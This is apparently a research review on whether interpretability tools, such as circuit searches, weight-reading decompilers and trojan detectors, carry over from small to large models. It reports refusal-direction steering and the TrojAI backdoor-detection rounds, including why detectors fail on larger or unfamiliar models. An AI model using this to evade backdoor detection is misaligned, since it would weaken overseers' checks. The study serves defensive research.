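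Estimating $\lambda$ requires labels from the target domain, because $\varepsilon_T(h')$ is a comparison with those labels. Suppose small and large models contain exactly the same mix of activations, so the divergence is 0, and a tool makes no errors on the small ones. If the correct labels are the same for the large models, $\lambda$ is 0 and the tool makes no errors there either. If they are all reversed, every rule is right in one domain exactly where it is wrong in the other, so $\lambda$ is 1 and the tool is always wrong on the large models. The unlabelled activations are identical in both cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about sample size, that more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but can't show which possible labelling is correct.

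*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) criticises $\lambda$ as usually intractable to compute and often so pessimistic that the bound is uninformative. It offers a bound that replaces $\lambda$ with the distance between the best labelling rules for the two domains. This distance is easier to interpret, but measuring it also requires target labels.

### When an assumption can replace labels

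An assumption about how two models are related can partly replace labels. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 11 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one model they computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests. They then ran a set of unlabelled prompts through both this model and a second one, fitted a linear map from the first model's activations to the second's, and used the map to translate the refusal direction into the second model's activations.

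When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, the carried direction had 54% of the effect of the second model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts raised this to 102%, while random directions achieved at most 1%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems achieved 2%. The effect depended on whether the prompts covered the region of activation space that the direction uses. Armstrong and colleagues prove that if two models correspond linearly on the data, the carried direction is wrong only in the part that the data don't cover. They use this result to define a coverage score between 0 and 1 that requires no labels from the second model. For refusal, runs scoring at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and runs below 0.8 recovered 4%.

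The text used to fit a map can cover less than it seems to. The ordinary questions included 600 from a science exam, but the map fitted on them recovered only 16% of the gain from a direction used to pick correct answers on that exam. The direction is applied to a question followed by a candidate answer, while the map was fitted only on questions.

These results are encouraging for transfer between sizes, but they concern single directions. Armstrong and colleagues did not test circuits or sparse autoencoder features. The coverage score also assumes that the linear correspondence holds, and they could confirm that the score tracks success only because they had labels for every model.

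### Why reweighting can't supply missing cases

Importance weighting is the usual correction for a shift in frequencies. It weights each training example by $w(x,y) = p_T(x,y)/p_S(x,y)$, which is how common such a case is in the target domain divided by how common it is in the source domain. If one kind of attention head makes up 5% of the small-model examples and 20% of the heads in a large model, each example of it counts four times.

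Reweighting can't correct for a kind of head that the small models never contain, because there are no examples of it to weight. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of medical data that include no women, which no weighting of the men can fix. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, show that the reweighted error estimate is also too optimistic, because it leaves out the error on cases unlike those in training. Suppose 70% of a large model's heads are of kinds found in the small models, and a tool errs on 10% of those and 60% of the rest. Its true error is $0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6 = 25\%$, but the reweighted estimate is 7%, or 10% if the weights are rescaled to average 1.

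A slight overlap between the domains doesn't help much. *Mandoline* (2021) explains that when only a few source examples resemble the target, those few get enormous weights and the effective sample size shrinks. The standard formula for that size is $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. If 5 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the others 0.5, the effective sample size is about 20.

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy that uses a small labelled sample from the target domain. Their method uses the cases that resemble the training data to set the weights, and adds the rest directly to the training set. In a toy problem, this worked with one labelled example from each of four regions, two of which were absent from the training data. To apply the method to interpretability tools, researchers would need a few known facts about mechanisms that occur only in large models.

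### Shortcuts and labels from one generator

Even a large set of labels may not determine what a tool learns. Li and colleagues trained their bracket classifiers on a million strings, each of which either satisfied two rules or broke both. The first rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the second also requires them to be properly nested. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. Another million such strings would not have shown which rule was right, because the two rules agree on all of them. The researchers then tested the models on strings such as ")(", which satisfy the counting rule but not the nesting rule. Some models followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group went by the first bracket, a shortcut that would have failed on the earlier strings. For models with two or three layers, the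 outcome could depend on the random seed.

An interpretability tool trained on labelled cases can learn to use anything that cases with the same label have in common. *Classifying the classifier* (2020) trained networks to infer another network's training settings from its weights. If the sabotaged models in a training set were made with one training recipe and the clean ones with another, a tool that reads weights could therefore get a perfect score by recognising the recipe.

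This risk is greatest when all the examples come from one generator. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* used about 533,000 programs from a single random generator, which picked functions about as often as they appear in a collection of handwritten programs. The researchers discarded programs that were too long or too slow to compile. In a sample of 10,000, about 60% gave the same outputs on 1,000 inputs as at least one other program in the dataset, although only about 5% were exact copies. The 1,000 programs used to test the decompiler were new but came from the same generator, so its 73% success rate applies to programs of that kind.

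A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a tool's errors on two networks from the same generator have correlation $\rho$. Then $n$ networks from that generator say as much about the tool's accuracy across generators as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

networks from separate generators would. If $\rho$ is 0.1, this number stays below 10 however large $n$ is.

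Trained networks can be just as repetitive. *Generative Modeling of Weights* (2025) found that the networks used to train a weight-generating system occupied a narrow region of weight space, while independently trained networks of about the same accuracy varied much more.

More varied sources do help. Falk, Schürholt and Borth (2025), in *The Impact of Model Zoo Size and Composition on Weight Space Learning*, studied a similar generator of image classifiers. They used two groups of 100 networks, each trained on a different dataset. The classifiers it produced averaged 16% accuracy across five datasets when the generator was trained on one group, 23% when it was trained on the other, and 50% when it was trained on both. Part of the gain came from having twice as many networks, but the mixture still did better when the total number of networks was the same. Adding networks from a single dataset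 stopped helping sooner than adding networks from several. However, when there were few networks overall, spreading them over more datasets made the results worse.

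## Do larger models work inside as smaller ones do?

A tool trained on small models can be right about larger ones only if both share something the tool can detect. On a few well-studied tasks, models of up to about 8 billion parameters usually reach the answer through the same steps. But the attention heads that carry out those steps differ from model to model, and each kind of head matters more in some models than in others.

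Two models can be alike at four levels, and each kind of tool depends on a different one.

| What is the same | Meaning | Tools that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The models, or two features inside them, respond to the same text in the same way | Automated labelers |
| Algorithm | The answer comes from the same steps | Decompilers, and other tools that describe mechanisms in a fixed vocabulary |
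| Components | Similar parts, in similar places and numbers, carry out the steps | Learned circuit searches |
| Geometry | The weights or activations encode the same information in the same way | Weight readers and activation readers |

Models can match at one level and differ at another. For example, when Lindner and colleagues compressed their sorting network, it still sorted but apparently used a different internal code. Weight readers and activation readers need the most similarity between models because they work on the raw numbers, while automated labelers need the least because they may not use weights or activation vectors at all. When models don't share the same geometry, a conversion between them is sometimes enough. Armstrong and colleagues, for instance, used linear maps to transfer a refusal direction between models.

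Small and large models may not even behave the same way on a task. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested GPT-2 small, the model in which researchers first mapped the John and Mary circuit. The correct name was the model's top prediction only 13% of the time, and the model ranked it above the other name 57% of the time, barely above chance. The study therefore compared circuits in models with about 1 billion parameters.

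### The same steps, carried out by different heads

Induction heads were the first mechanism that researchers followed across many sizes of language model. An induction head attends to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* studied 34 transformers during training, using repeated sequences of random tokens to identify these heads. At every size, models with more than one layer formed the heads in a short period early in training, when they also gained most of their ability to use earlier text. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of that gain shifted too.

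In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) compared whole circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia models share their training data and come with copies saved throughout training. For each of four tasks, including the John and Mary completion and the continuation of a range of years, the researchers searched each copy for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

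Tigges and colleagues analysed the John and Mary circuit in most detail. Some heads detect which name has occurred twice, others pass this information on, and a last group copies the other name to the output. In the model with 160 million parameters, individual heads gained and lost these roles during training. For instance, one head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, and others took over. But the steps stayed the same. In every model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the expected heads generally accounted for more than half of the effect at each step. Larger models used more components, and the smallest model lacked one type of head that the others had. They caution that they studied only one family of models and easy tasks, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

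Trott found a similar contrast between function and location in heads that attend to the previous token. At each of four Pythia sizes, the study compared nine publicly released models that differed only in their random training seed. The heads appeared at nearly the same point in training in all the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens, and a single curve explained 95% of the variation across sizes and seeds. Their location was less predictable. At the smallest size, the strongest heads were in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. A tool that looks for these heads in a fixed layer could therefore fail on the same model trained from a different seed. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output.

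The most detailed recent comparison is by Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. Their prompts list short sentences with invented labels, such as "foo" after compliments and "bar" after complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. In three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters from different developers, they found the same procedure:

1. Heads in the middle layers record, at each label, what class of sentence it followed.
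2. Heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label.
3. A gate controls the readers. If no label has occurred twice, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful.
4. Other heads, called brakes, suppress the label that the model saw most recently.

A step counted as shared if the same intervention pushed the answer in the same direction in each model, clearly beyond chance. The effects didn't have to be equal in size, and they differed by up to a factor of three. The readers were in layers 21 to 29 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and in layers 14 to 27 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B. The gate was also much weaker in Llama, which still gave a label to 67% of prompts with no repeated label, compared with 10% for Qwen.

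In Llama, some heads had a different role. Those that score highest on a standard test for induction heads keep the readers from copying, and disabling them made the right label more likely. A tool trained to treat such heads as helping a model copy labels would predict the opposite of their actual effect.

### What changes with size

Gao and Gao then repeated the search from scratch in each of four sizes of Qwen3. They measured performance by a margin, the natural logarithm of the right label's probability divided by the wrong label's. A margin of 1 means the right label is about 2.7 times as probable as the wrong one.

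| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers found | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Margin lost by removing each reader in turn, summed | 2.1 | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Largest reader's effect, as a share of the margin | 22% | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Margin when the label words are swapped | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |

Readers, brakes and a gate were present at every size. (The counts of readers aren't strictly comparable, because Gao and Gao screened 288 heads in the two smaller models and 640 in the two larger ones.) But the balance between the parts changed, and behaviour changed with it, so models can share an algorithm and still give different answers. The last row comes from prompts that label sentences about animals "food" and sentences about food "animal". In the smallest model, the examples and the ordinary meanings of the words cancel out, while the largest model follows the examples.

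Some locations did recur within the family. The two models with 36 layers had their five strongest readers and five strongest brakes in exactly the same positions, and the two with 28 layers shared nine reader positions. Gao and Gao can't tell whether this comes from the models' initialization, the order of their training data or the task. The overlap could make a learned circuit search look more general than it is when it moves between sizes of one family, for example from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters, since the search might do well by memorizing positions that don't matter in another family.

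Larger models can also rely on a different mechanism from smaller ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* disabled attention heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and measured how well they still learned a task from ten examples in the prompt. In the smallest model, disabling induction heads did about as much damage as disabling function vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did no more damage than disabling random heads, provided the strongest function vector heads were left intact. Disabling function vector heads still did a lot of damage in these models.

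This result seems to contradict the 2022 work because the two papers measured different abilities. The 2022 paper measured how much easier a token is to predict late in a text than early in it. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. So induction heads still have an effect in large models, but studying a small model would give a misleading impression of how much they help large ones learn from examples.

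A model's architecture can matter more than its size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three from the Qwen2.5 family, in which groups of attention heads share some of their weights. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another until a model had lost 80% of its ability to continue a repeated pattern. This took 22 heads in the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and 28 in the one with 6.9 billion, but only 2 to 6 in the Qwen models, even at 7 billion parameters. Size also mattered within the Qwen family. The most important head for the John and Mary task was in layer 23 of the 0.5-billion-parameter model but in the first layer of the two larger ones.

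Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to the shared weights, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and tokenizer. Gao and Gao's results count against a general rule, because Qwen3-4B shares weights between heads in the same way, yet its label-copying is spread over about 90 readers. Removing any one of the heads they tested lowered the margin by at most 0.14, though they removed heads only at the last position of the prompt. The first-layer result is also hard to interpret, because a head that early may matter for almost anything the model does. Venkatesh compared it with a random head from the middle layers, which can't rule that out.

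Sometimes a smaller model can't do the task, so it has no working mechanism to compare with the larger model's. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice test. Chinchilla was right 68% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter version was right 26% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and it also failed an artificial version of the task that required no knowledge.

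The standard methods of hand analysis worked on the 70-billion-parameter model. Of its 5,200 attention heads and MLPs, 45 accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the right letter. Replacing the outputs of these 45 with their values from another question mostly switched the answer to that question's letter. This is good evidence that people can find circuits in a model of this size, but not that larger models use the same circuits as small ones, because the smaller models couldn't do the task.

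### The missing gate

Gao and Gao also trained a transformer with only 3.4 million parameters from scratch on an artificial version of their labelling task. They trained it six times, using two mixtures of prompts, and it learned the task every time. Each trained network stored sentence classes at the labels and had one or two readers, but none had a gate. A direction fitted to distinguish prompts with repeated labels from prompts without them was right on 45% to 62% of new cases, roughly the same as guessing. Adding this direction to the activations had no consistent effect.

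Their explanation is that the small network's training did not reward a gate on copying. The network saw only labelled examples, so copying a label was always right. Most ordinary text contains no labelled examples, so a language model that copied a label whenever it could would usually be wrong.

To test this, they made a third mixture in which the answer could be predicted only if a label had repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. The fitted direction was now right on 81% to 100% of new cases. In two of the runs, pushing the activations towards "no repeats" cut the margin on prompts with repeated labels from about 9 to about 1, while a random push of the same size left it at 6 to 7. In this case, whether a gate developed depended on the training data rather than the number of parameters.

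This is a problem for training interpretability tools on toy models. A tool trained on the first six networks would have no label for the gate in Qwen3, because none of those networks has one. Gao and Gao could fix their toy model because they had already found the gate in larger models, but researchers can't do the same for a mechanism they haven't discovered.

### When circuits don't transfer within one model

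A circuit can also fail to transfer between versions of a task within the same model. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote several versions of each of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. In one task, the model reads what some labelled boxes contain and must say what is in one of them. The versions differ in, for example, which box the question is about. The researchers found a circuit for each version, then tested it on other versions in the same model.

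Let $f(C_i, D_j)$ be the faithfulness of the circuit for version $i$ on prompts from version $j$. The shortfall from using the wrong circuit is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Rai and colleagues counted a failure when this shortfall exceeded the noise in the scores, which they estimated by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of versions across GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86 pairs only one did, and in 7 neither did.

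Of the 136 pairs, 93 (68%) had at least one failure. Counting each direction separately gives 100 failures in 272 tests, or 37%. Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But the definition counts any failure that exceeds the noise, even a small one. The box task also supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. All nine pairs from the task of continuing a repeated sequence, the kind that induction heads perform, transferred both ways.

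Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, warn against treating different-looking circuits as different mechanisms. They extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying only how common the copied tokens were. Circuits for different token frequencies contained different connections, but so did circuits from repeated runs at the same frequency. Connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The tests can detect differences in mechanism, as they did in small transformers that had learned two separate rules.

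The two results are compatible because making a word rarer doesn't change the steps for copying it, while asking about the eighth item instead of the first may require different steps. Rai and colleagues' data also suggest that overlap is a poor predictor of whether circuits are interchangeable. On a scale where 1 means identical circuits, the median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred only one way.

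The attention heads in models of different sizes don't correspond, so researchers can't run one model's circuit in the other. They have to compare what the heads do, as Tigges and colleagues did. They also need a baseline for how much the circuit within each model varies with the prompts, because an apparent mismatch between a small model's circuit and a large model's may come from a change in prompts that would have changed the small model's circuit too.

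### Explanations that hold only on familiar inputs

Even for a small model, a simplified description may be accurate only on the inputs used to check it. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets. They then simplified the vectors that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, keeping only the directions in which those vectors varied most. Researchers often do this to make such vectors readable. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made almost exactly the same predictions as the original, even with as few as four directions left. On new arrangements, the original stayed nearly perfect, but the simplified model's predictions often differed from it.

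Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues made the head attend only to its top-scoring position. The simplified model matched the original on everything except inputs nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better, so someone relying on it would have overestimated the original model.

The same paper found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head left 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in another language. That head behaved like an induction head, so the simplification understated how well one of the most widely shared mechanisms works on new data. The gap was smaller for spaces and keywords, which depend more on nearby text.

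Friedman and colleagues changed the data, not the size of the model, but Lieberum and colleagues found the same difficulty in a 70-billion-parameter model. They reduced the heads that choose the answer letter to three dimensions with no loss of performance on ordinary questions, and the reduced heads looked like they followed a simple rule, "find the Nth item in the list". When they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, the reduced heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. A tool that labeled these heads "finds the Nth item" would seem correct on every ordinary multiple-choice question, although the label is only partly true.

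## How well do tools that read weights carry over to larger networks?

There is little evidence that tools that read weights carry over to larger networks. The most accurate ones often accept only networks of one exact shape, so each new architecture needs a newly trained tool and a new set of labelled examples. These examples also become scarcer as networks grow, because each one requires training another large network.

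Most of the evidence concerns two kinds of tool, decompilers and trojan detectors. Researchers have tested decompilers, which try to recover a network's whole program, on very small networks. Trojan detectors only check whether a network contains a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave. The TrojAI programme tested them for several years, on networks with up to 9 billion parameters.

### Turning weights into input

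A network's weights form matrices of many shapes, but a transformer takes a sequence of vectors that all have the same length. A tool that uses a transformer to read weights must therefore pad the matrices or cut them up, and this choice limits which networks it can accept.

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* represents each weight matrix as one token of 2,000 numbers. The token contains the matrix's entries in a single row, a short code for the matrix's shape, layer, attention head and role (query, key or MLP, for example), and zeros to fill the remaining space. The decompiler receives 8 to 42 tokens per compiled transformer, one for each matrix. This format can't hold large matrices, such as the 768 by 768 ones typical of GPT-2 small, which have about 590,000 entries each.

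*Inverse Tracr* (Baker, 2023) uses a format without this limit. Each block holds up to 512 weights, and larger matrices continue in the next block. Each block also includes a code for the type of weights it holds, a marker if it is the last block of its matrix, and an outline of the network's attention and MLP layers. Any network fits this format in principle, but GPT-2 small, with about 125 million weights, would need about 244,000 blocks. A transformer reading them would compare each block with all the earlier ones, which means about 30 billion comparisons for every attention head.

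### What decompilers recover

The decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* has an encoder that takes in all the weights and a decoder that writes the program one token at a time. The paper reports that the decompiler reproduced about 30% of the test programs exactly, in a different test from the one that produced the 73% success rate given earlier.

| | Shown the correct program so far | Writing freely |
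|---|---|---|
| Output identical to the source program | 30% | 26% |
| Output runs | 60% | 91% |
| Output does the same thing as the source | 41% | 73% |

In the first test, the decompiler predicts each token after seeing the correct program up to that point. Nobody has the correct program in real use, so the relevant results are from free writing, where the decompiler continues from its own earlier tokens. These results are better on every measure except exact matches, possibly because the decompiler can stay consistent with its own earlier choices.

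The 73% figure is generous as a measure of interpretability, because nearly half of the freely written programs differed from the source but gave the same outputs. Some of the differences are trivial, such as taking the absolute value of a number that is never negative instead of replacing negative values with zero. But two programs can also reach the same outputs through different steps, in which case the decompiled program would show what the network computes but not how.

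Baker's decompilers are the closer test of whether the approach could work on trained weights, because Baker tried them on three kinds of network. Some networks came straight from the Tracr compiler, and others were compiled networks compressed into fewer dimensions. The rest had all their weights trained from random starting values, with a compiled network as the teacher.

| Kind of network | Networks in the dataset | Tokens right | Programs with at least 70% of tokens right | Programs entirely right |
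|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled | about 900,000 | 73% | 58% | 0.4% |
| Compiled, then compressed | 150,000 | 66% | 38% | 0.3% |
| All weights trained | 71,000 | 60% | 8% | 0.0% |

Baker considers 60% impressive for networks trained from scratch, but some tokens are predictable without looking at the weights. In Baker's two-line example program, four of the ten tokens are placeholders for unused slots or the names of new variables in numerical order. The share of programs that came out entirely right is a stricter measure. If errors were independent, a decompiler would need to get 98.3% of tokens right to reproduce half of all 40-token programs exactly.

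Baker also had fewer examples of the compressed and trained networks and used a smaller decompiler for them (377 million parameters, compared with 774 million for the compiled ones), so the fall in scores can't be attributed to trained weights alone. On compressed networks, even a decompiler with 42 million parameters memorized its training examples. Baker suggests that training leaves random variation in every network, which a decompiler can use to recognise individual networks instead of learning how weights relate to programs. If so, the problem should also affect ordinary networks, whose weights all come from training.

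The trained networks were also easier to decompile than ordinary ones. Baker trained them to match the output of each layer of the compiled teacher, so they had to follow the program's steps. An ordinary network is trained only on its final answers and may settle on other steps. Baker also trained a separate decompiler for each kind of network, so the results don't show how a decompiler trained on compiled weights would do on trained ones.

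The size of these tools is another obstacle. The decompiler in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* has roughly a thousand times as many parameters as its targets, and Atkinson's weight reader for image networks was over 300 times the size of the networks it read. At a ratio of a thousand, a target with 8 billion parameters would need a decompiler with 8 trillion. The output would also be hard to use, since a person can need several minutes to understand even 5 to 12 lines of RASP.

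### How TrojAI tested detectors

*Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* suggests a less ambitious use for tools that read weights: checking networks for particular features such as backdoors (also called trojans). TrojAI teams had been working on this since 2020.

In each round, according to Reese and colleagues, NIST (the US standards agency) and its partners trained a set of models for one kind of task, such as recognising traffic signs or answering questions, and planted trojans in about half of them. Teams received some of these models with labels and used them to build detectors. They sent each detector to NIST as self-contained software, and NIST ran it without internet access on test models the teams never saw. The organisers kept the test models private because people could otherwise have examined them by hand, and the aim was automatic detection.

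The main metric in later rounds was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. Training and test models usually came from the same process, so a high AUC means that a detector works on new models similar to those it was trained on, not that it would work on larger ones.

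The organisers made 19,264 models in all, but the number of labelled models per round fell sharply once the models became large.

| Round | Labelled training models | Average storage per model |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, August 2020 | 1,104 | 0.16 GB |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 0.01 GB |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 0.6 GB |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12.7 GB |
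| Language models, October 2024 | 11 | 2.2 GB |

### Accuracy against portability

One team, ICSI, computed simple statistics for every layer of each network, such as the smallest, largest and average weight and measures of how strongly the layer's matrix stretches its inputs. The team then trained an ordinary classifier to learn which combinations of these statistics are associated with a trojan. This detector scored an AUC of 0.95 or more in five of seven rounds, which covered malware detection, game-playing and language tasks. It scored 0.75 in an object-detection round and 0.72 in the last of three malware rounds.

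Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used the individual weights instead. Their method has four main steps:

1. Subtract the weights of a reference model, the public model from which all the others were fine-tuned, if there is one. Divide each matrix by its standard deviation.
2. Find the 25 matrices that best separate clean from trojaned models in the training set.
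3. Within those matrices, compute the AUC that each single weight would achieve as a detector. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction, since a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.
4. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of these weights by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

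Huster and colleagues' method scored between 0.89 and 1.00 with one fixed configuration in five of the six rounds of their main comparison. But a classifier trained on one architecture can't be reused on a larger one, because a particular weight in one architecture has no counterpart in another, so they trained a separate classifier for each.

A team from SRI International built a more portable detector. It describes each layer by histograms of its weights and eigenvalues, then combines the layers without regard to their order. The input has the same form for networks of any size, which the team hoped would help with unfamiliar architectures. The detector can be compared with the linear method on three rounds.

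| Round | AUC from layer histograms | AUC from individual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Game-playing, July 2023 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The portable detector did worse each time, and much worse on image classification. The two methods differ in other ways too, so portability may not be the whole reason. The SRI team suspects that the order of layers matters after all, and that histograms discard too much information. The detector could be tried on a larger network, but these scores come from within single rounds, so they don't show that it would work there.

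The same team tried learning from raw weights, using a design that gives the same answer however the neurons are ordered. In a round on detecting malicious PDF files, this design reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for histograms. However, ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights needed more than the 24 GB of memory on the team's graphics card, so the team tested the design only on that round's very small models.

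### Why a reference model helps

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models when a reference set is available. Results from Huster and colleagues help explain why a common starting point matters. When networks start from different random weights, different neurons can perform the same function in each, so comparing weights position by position makes little sense. Fine-tuned copies of one model mostly keep the same functions in the same neurons.

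As a simple remedy, Huster and colleagues tested sorting the numbers in each matrix from smallest to largest. This discards the numbers' positions but makes matrices from different networks comparable. On four sets of networks trained from random weights, sorting raised the average AUC from 0.67 to 0.94. On three sets of fine-tuned networks, where positions carried useful information, it lowered the average from 0.98 to 0.85.

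This is fairly useful to anyone checking a fine-tuned version of a large public model, because the original can serve as the reference. It doesn't help if the original is itself suspect.

Nobody has a convincing account of what these detectors pick up. Huster and colleagues found that the average size of an image classifier's weights was no better than chance at telling trojaned models from clean ones, even though a trojaned model has to react strongly to a small trigger and might be expected to have larger weights. A classifier that used the size of each matrix separately was right 64% of the time, so the sizes do contain some information, but not as a simple overall increase. Without an explanation of why a pattern appears in small networks, there is little reason to expect it in large ones.

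### Too few labels

The ninth TrojAI round shows how quickly labelled models run out. It had 210 for training, but they covered three language tasks and three architectures, and Huster and colleagues needed a classifier for each of the nine combinations. That left about 23 models per classifier, and many of the classifiers did poorly.

A short calculation suggests why. Suppose a network has 100 million weights and none of them carries any information about trojans. With 11 trojaned and 12 clean models, the chance that a given weight separates the two groups perfectly by luck is

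$$\frac{2}{\binom{23}{11}} = \frac{2}{1{,}352{,}078} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$$

so about 150 of the 100 million weights would look like perfect detectors. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is far below one. Choosing the best matrices first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The calculation fits the finding by Huster and colleagues that their method generally needs about 50 training models, although some architectures needed fewer.

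Larger networks also need more labels, because they have more weights that can match the labels by chance. But TrojAI had fewer labels for larger networks.

To find out how much the shortage of labels mattered, Huster and colleagues added the round's test models to the training set and evaluated the classifiers on the holdout models. By Reese and colleagues' counts, this tripled the training set to 630 models, or about 70 per classifier. Every classifier now had an AUC of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. These results were better but still well below the method's usual ones, so the shortage wasn't the only difficulty.

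### Size and spare capacity

Reese and colleagues also tested the effect of size more directly. With the dataset and type of trigger held fixed, the ICSI detector became less accurate as the image classifiers grew. They argue that a small network has little room for a trojan, so planting one requires large changes to individual weights. In a large network, many small changes can add up to the same effect, and each is hard to tell from ordinary variation.

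They caution that part of the decline may come from having too few labeled training examples, since larger networks yield more statistics and so require more examples. The networks also differed in architecture, and trojans may be easier to detect in some architectures than in others.

Huster and colleagues found something similar in the ninth round. On question answering, the hardest of the three tasks, their detector did better on the simpler architectures, DistilBERT and Electra, than on RoBERTa. They take this as evidence that spare capacity makes trojans harder to detect, and suggest that developers could make detection easier by using models no larger than the task requires. This would be hard to apply to general-purpose language models, which aren't built for a single task.

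NIST researchers tried to measure spare capacity directly, but only in toy networks that sort dots on a plane into two classes. They recorded which neurons in a layer were on or off for each dot. A layer of 8 neurons has $2^8 = 256$ possible patterns, or 128 for each of the two classes. If the dots of one class are spread evenly over $k$ patterns, the layer's inefficiency for that class is

$$D = \log_2 \frac{128}{k}$$

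A class that uses 16 patterns therefore has an inefficiency of 3, and one that uses 32 has an inefficiency of 2. The researchers expected a trojan to make a network use more patterns, which would lower $D$ for the affected class.

In one comparison, a trojan shifted the measure by at least 0.45 for one class and 0.70 for the other. But retraining the same network from new random weights typically changed the measure by up to about 0.46, so the smaller shift could be noise. On a harder arrangement of dots, two interlocking spirals, the shifts could be as small as 0.03. The method also compares a suspect network with a clean one trained for the same task. These experiments make the idea of spare capacity more concrete but provide no evidence about large models.

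### Detectors outside their own round

Detectors often did badly on models from a different round, even when the task was the same. Reese and colleagues took detectors of every kind, not just weight readers, from three successive image-classification rounds and ran them on the models from all three. One team's later detectors did well on their own round and the earliest one, and reasonably well on the round between, but the team had already seen training models from those earlier rounds. None of the detectors that Reese and colleagues discuss did well on a round after its own. Testing on a later round is closer to what a user would face.

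Some detectors also overfitted to their training models. In the last of these rounds, one team's early entries were very accurate on the training models but poor on the test models. But scores on the test and holdout sets were similar, so teams don't seem to have learned about the test models by submitting repeatedly.

Detectors can sometimes handle a type of trigger they weren't trained on. Huster and colleagues trained detectors on small image classifiers with one type of trigger and tested them on classifiers with another. With sorted weights, the AUC ranged from 0.83 to 1.00. But in the thirteenth TrojAI round, where the training and test models differed in their triggers and in other ways, the same basic method scored 0.52. The only team to exceed 0.8 in that round used trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the trojan rather than for traces in the weights.

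The linear detector's output also didn't show that it was failing. Besides AUC, TrojAI measured cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes and is better when lower. In the thirteenth round the linear detector scored 1.14, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering "50%" for every model. The ICSI detector had the same problem in the last malware round, with a cross-entropy of 0.97, although its AUC of 0.72 means that it still ranked the models better than chance.

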